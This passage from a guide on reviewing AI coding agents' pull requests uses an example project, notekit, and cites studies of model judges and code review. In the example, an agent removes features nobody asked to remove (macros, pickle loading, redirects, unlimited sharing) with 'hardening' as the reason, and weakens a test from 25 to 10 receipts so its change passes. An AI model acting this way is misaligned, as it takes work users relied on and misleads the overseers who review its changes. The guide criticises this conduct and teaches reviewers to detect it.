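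The judges often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.367. Yan and Kjolstad also looked for signs that the judges favoured their own models. The judges gave the same verdict on 95.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, compared with 79.1% of the other agents' runs. But nearly all of GPT-5.5's runs were clean, so two judges who usually answered "clean" would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was lower on GPT-5.5's runs (0.167) than on the rest (0.364).

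Yan and Kjolstad conclude that the difference in raw agreement doesn't show favouritism. Favouritism is still possible, because agreement between two judges can't reveal which one was lenient, and the analysis had no human verdicts for comparison. The judges also weren't told to look for lost functionality. The method is cheap, at about $0.23 per judgement.

For notekit, the greater risk may be that the agent and the reviewer share a preference for caution. If the agent removes the pickle option because pickle is dangerous, a reviewer model with similar training may approve the change for the same reason. Pickle is dangerous, but neither model would have checked whether users need their old notes.

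*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), an indirect comparison from medicine, had models answer clinical questions where safety training might discourage a useful answer. Claude Opus, for example, gave a doctor a schedule for reducing a sedative but refused to give one to a patient who was running out. In a detailed evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 found that 551 responses left out something the person needed. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 477 of them (86.6%) as having no harmful omission.

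Gringras blames the judge's leniency on its scoring rules, which were lenient towards refusals that directed people to other help. Two doctors used the same rules, and each agreed with the judge about as well as, or better than, they agreed with each other, so the leniency may not come from a shared preference for caution. A better judge using the same rules would be lenient towards the same refusals.

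No one has tested whether model reviewers approve removals more readily when the stated reason is safety. Researchers could show reviewers the same deletion, explained either as reducing risk or as simplifying the code, and compare how often they report the lost functionality. They could repeat the test with reviewers from the coding agent's own developer and from other companies. If reviewers reported the loss less often when given the risk explanation, that would suggest a preference for safety. A larger gap among reviewers from the agent's developer would suggest that shared training contributes to it.

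### Asking for losses instead of a verdict

"Is this change safe?" is a poor question for finding lost functionality, because removing a risky feature can make the honest answer "yes". The owner should ask for the losses themselves:

```text
You have notekit's old code, the diff and the owner's request.
List everything users could do before that they now can't do,
or can do less well. Include changed defaults, new limits,
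rejected inputs and weakened tests.
For each item, give:
- the line in the diff
- the old and new behaviour
- the users affected
- the words in the request that name this feature, or "none"
Include an item even if you think the change is an improvement.
If you find nothing, list the functions you checked.
```

Asking for exact words stops the reviewer from treating "safe to expose to the public" as permission for every removal. Under the second-to-last instruction, the reviewer finds losses and the owner decides whether they are justified.

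The following answers are invented to illustrate the difference, and a real model might do better or worse. Asked whether the change is safe, a reviewer might reply:

```text
Yes. The change stops macros and pickle files from running
untrusted code. It also limits redirects and bulk sharing.
All tests pass.
```

This answer mentions all four code changes but presents each loss as a benefit. It also relies on the edited test. The longer prompt might produce this table instead:

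| Line | Old behaviour | New behaviour | Users affected | Named in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Notes can contain macros | Macros don't run | People who add up expenses with macros | None |
| B | Pickle notes open | `load` rejects them | People with old notes | None |
| C | `fetch` follows redirects by default | It stops at the first address | People who save pages that have moved | None |
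| D | Everyone on the list gets the note | Only the first 10 people do | People who share with larger groups | None |
| E | The test requires 25 receipts | It requires 10 | The owner, who loses the warning about D | None |

The owner can check each row against the diff. If the reviewer can run code, it should also supply a command that shows the old and new results, to help the owner dismiss false alarms quickly.

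An empty table wouldn't prove that nothing was lost. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing model judges on a small set of trusted examples. The owner could do this by deleting a few features from a copy of notekit, giving each deletion a plausible safety reason, and counting how many the reviewer reports. Adding some harmless changes would show how often it raises a false alarm. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same deletions as the first.

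## What should a human reviewer check?

A human reviewer should identify what functionality users would lose from the change, then decide whether the loss is justified. Tools and a second model can do much of the work of finding losses, but the decision needs somebody who knows the project and its users. A checklist of likely losses seems useful, although the evidence that checklists help reviewers is mixed.

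### Do checklists help?

*Less is More* (2022) tested 150 developers, who each reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code, which wrote passwords to a log when a database error occurred and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. One group of developers received no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. Two other groups were also asked to look for security problems but were given a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with only the seven items relevant to this code.

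| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 items | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request made a large difference, but the checklists added no significant benefit. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws, so a poor choice of items doesn't explain the result. However, the groups were so small that a modest benefit could have gone undetected, and a few developers said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after the review.

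Developers without instructions most often said they missed the logged passwords because they were focusing on something other than security. The owner of notekit could make the opposite mistake, since someone reviewing a change meant to make software safer will probably look for remaining dangers and could overlook a missing feature.

Another experiment compared unguided review with an 18-item checklist and with a guided version of the checklist, which led the reviewer through the same items one class or method at a time. The 67 participants were professional Java developers, most of whom rarely reviewed code. They found few defects under any condition, averaging 12.5% of those in a small change and 7.5% and 2.4% of those in two large ones. The checklist seemed to help with the harder of the large changes. The guided version seemed to help with the small change, but that effect disappeared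 once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and review time. The guided version also took about half an hour longer.

*Less is More* cites two earlier studies with more favourable results, in which reviewers with a checklist found more problems than reviewers without one. None of these experiments involved lost functionality. The safest reading is that the reviewer's aim matters most. Notekit's owner should therefore start with a single instruction, "Find what users have lost", and use a short checklist as a reminder of where to look.

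### How people review agents' changes

A project's maintainers may reject a change even if it passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each one.

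The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, compared with 34.9 points before it.

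That gap doesn't measure capability loss, because the maintainers could reject a change for breaking other code, but also for not solving the problem or being badly written. They couldn't run the tests, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 68% does show how much a verdict depends on who gives it. The verdict depends less on the reviewer when the question has a factual answer, such as whether old notes still open.

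Many agent-written changes may never get a human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but in 57.63% of those, only other agents took part. So about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded review by a person, although maintainers may also read changes without commenting.

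People seem particularly useful for noticing what is missing. In reviews of the instruction files that developers write for agents, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that 24.6% of human comments concerned completeness, compared with 5.4% of comments by AI reviewers. In the same study, three AI reviewers given the same changes and the full projects together raised only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The figures could differ for program code, where an AI reviewer can run tests.

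But agents also give reviewers a lot to read. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Cut?* that reviewers delete a notable portion of AI-generated code, but have to examine it first. They built a model that predicts which functions reviewers will delete. Given one function that reviewers deleted and one they kept, it ranks the deleted one higher about 87% of the time. This could save reading time, but the model can only rank functions that are in the pull request, so it can't identify one the agent removed.

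### Nine questions for the reviewer

The reviewer should read deleted lines before added ones, starting with the tests. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who started with the tests found more defects in them and just as many in the main code. Starting there also helps when an agent wrote the change, because an edited test often shows which changes in behaviour the agent had detected.

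| | Question | Signal in the diff | What to ask the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the change edit existing tests? | Deleted or altered `assert` lines, new `skip` marks | "What does the old test report on the new code?" |
| 2 | Did it delete anything public? | Removed functions, commands or routes | "What used this, and what should those callers use now?" |
| 3 | Did it change a default? | Two lines that differ only after an equals sign | "What changes for people who never chose a value?" |
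| 4 | Does it reject or skip input that used to work? | A new early `return` or `raise`, or a missing branch | "Show me an ordinary input that no longer works." |
| 5 | Does it add a limit? | `[:10]`, `min(...)`, a shorter timeout | "What happens to the first item over the limit, and who finds out?" |
| 6 | Does it turn errors into empty results? | `except` followed by `pass` or `return []` | "How can a user tell a failure from an empty result?" |
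| 7 | Does it switch a feature off? | A setting that goes from `True` to `False` | "Who had this on, and how can they turn it back on?" |
| 8 | Can fewer people use something? | A new `admin` check, a shorter list of roles | "Which accounts could do this before and can't now?" |
| 9 | Is the only reason a word such as "hardened" or "unsafe"? | That word in a comment or commit message, with no attack described | "Which attack does this stop, and why won't a narrower change do?" |

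Question 6 is easy to overlook because the new code looks careful:

```diff
-    return load_json(path)
+    try:
+        return load_json(path)
+    except Exception:
+        return ""
```

A damaged file now opens as an empty note, and a user who saves that note may overwrite recoverable text. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite an analysis of 623 million code changes by the company GitClear, in which constructs that hide errors rose 47% after 2023. AI coding tools spread over the same period, but that doesn't show that they caused the rise.

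A word like "unsafe" may well be an accurate answer to Question 9, as it is for pickle, but it doesn't give the reviewer anything to check. A useful answer includes an input that caused harm before the change but no longer does, so the reviewer can try it.

The reviewer should ask the agent for evidence with every answer, such as a line number or a command to run. Agents are unreliable judges of their own work even when they have no reason to hide anything. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that when agents looked for unneeded code in their own patches, 65.7% of what they flagged was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. Those rates may not carry over to finding lost functionality, which is a different task.

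### What to leave to tools

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists attention switching and decision fatigue among the things that make reviews slower and less effective. A reviewer who has spent an hour searching for changed defaults will have less attention left for deciding whether the changes matter.

A reviewer can answer Questions 1, 2 and 3 almost entirely with tools. Running the old tests on the new code covers Question 1, and comparing the interfaces of the two versions covers Questions 2 and 3. A script that prints the settings and permissions from both versions can provide most of the information needed to answer Questions 7 and 8.

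For Questions 4, 5 and 6, a text search can suggest places to look. With the labels used earlier for the two versions of notekit, the owner could run:

```bash
git diff before after | grep -E '^-.*(def |if |assert)'
git diff before after | grep -E '^\+.*(raise |except|return None|\[:[0-9])'
```

The first command prints deleted lines that contain a function definition, a condition or a test assertion. The second prints added lines that may reject input, hide an error or cut a list short. On notekit's diff they print five lines, one for each of the agent's changes. On a larger diff they would produce many false alarms. They would also miss a limit written as `recipients[:MAX]`, so the questions still apply when the commands print nothing.

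A person needs to handle all of question 9 and make the decision that follows each of the other questions. A tool can detect that `load` no longer accepts pickle files, but not that a customer has ten years of notes in that format.

### Organising the change for review

Reviewers do worse on larger and more complex changes, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, and agent-written code already takes more discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code by other people. The owner can make the job easier by telling the agent, before it starts, to split its work into commits that each do one kind of thing:

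```text
1. Tests: record what macros, pickle files and redirects do now.
2. Refactoring: move the loading code into its own file.
3. Removal: load() no longer reads pickle files.
4. Tests: replace test_load_pickle with test_load_refuses_pickle.
5. Addition: fetch() refuses addresses on the private network.
```

*Pin Behavior With Early Tests*, a short guide to structuring changes, recommends first committing tests of existing behavior because they give reviewers a stable baseline and separate intended changes from accidental ones. Each kind of commit has a simple check. The first should touch only test files and pass on the old code. The second should pass every existing test without edits to those tests. The third should consist almost entirely of deletions, so a reviewer can read it as a list of what is being removed.

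Keeping refactoring separate from functional changes matters because a real deletion is hard to spot among hundreds of moved lines. If the agent has already mixed the two, `git diff --color-moved` shows moved lines in a different colour from added and deleted ones.

Separate commits also let the owner accept one removal and reject another. With notekit's single diff, the owner has to edit the agent's work by hand to keep the new redirect setting and drop the limit on sharing.

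Splitting a change into several commits can hide the loss of a feature. One commit could put macros behind a new setting that is on by default, and a later one could change the default to off. Each looks minor by itself, but together they take macros away from everyone who doesn't change the setting. The owner should therefore also run the automated comparisons on the first and last versions.

Asking the agent to shrink its change by cutting code that seems unnecessary is riskier. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* also tested automatic methods for trimming agents' patches. Most of the code these methods removed by mistake implemented behaviour that no test exercised, which is the behaviour whose loss a reviewer is least likely to notice before a user complains.

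### The checklist applied to notekit

The owner takes the questions in order:

1. **Tests.** Change E replaces 25 receipts with 10. The owner asks for the old test's result on the new code, and it fails. Before reading any of `notekit.py`, the owner knows that something has happened to sharing.
2. **Public items.** Change A deletes `run_macro`. The agent searches the project and reports that nothing else calls it. That is true but beside the point, because the macros are in users' notes. The owner has to look there, or ask users.
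3. **Defaults.** Change C turns `follow_redirects` from `True` to `False`. Anyone who calls `fetch` with only an address will notice when a page has moved.
4. **Rejected input.** Change B removes the branch for pickle files. The line that now rejects them, `raise ValueError("unknown format")`, was there before, so it has no plus sign. A reviewer who looked only for new errors would miss this one.
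5. **Limits.** Change D adds `[:10]`, which explains the failing test. The agent's answer about the eleventh recipient should be that this person gets nothing and nobody finds out.
6. **Hidden errors.** The diff adds no code that catches an error.
7. **Features switched off.** The redirect setting has already come up under Question 3, and the diff changes no other setting.
8. **Permissions.** Notekit's four functions have no permission checks, before or after.
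9. **Reasons.** "Hardened input handling" is the only reason given. For pickle files, the agent can name an attack and supply a file that demonstrates it. For the limit on sharing, it can say only that the limit reduces spam, and the owner can disprove that by calling `share` twice.

The owner doesn't merge the pull request. The agent has to restore the sharing code and its test, and resubmit the pickle removal as a separate commit, with a declaration and a way to convert old files. Macros and redirects wait until the owner decides who can write notes and which addresses `fetch` may open.
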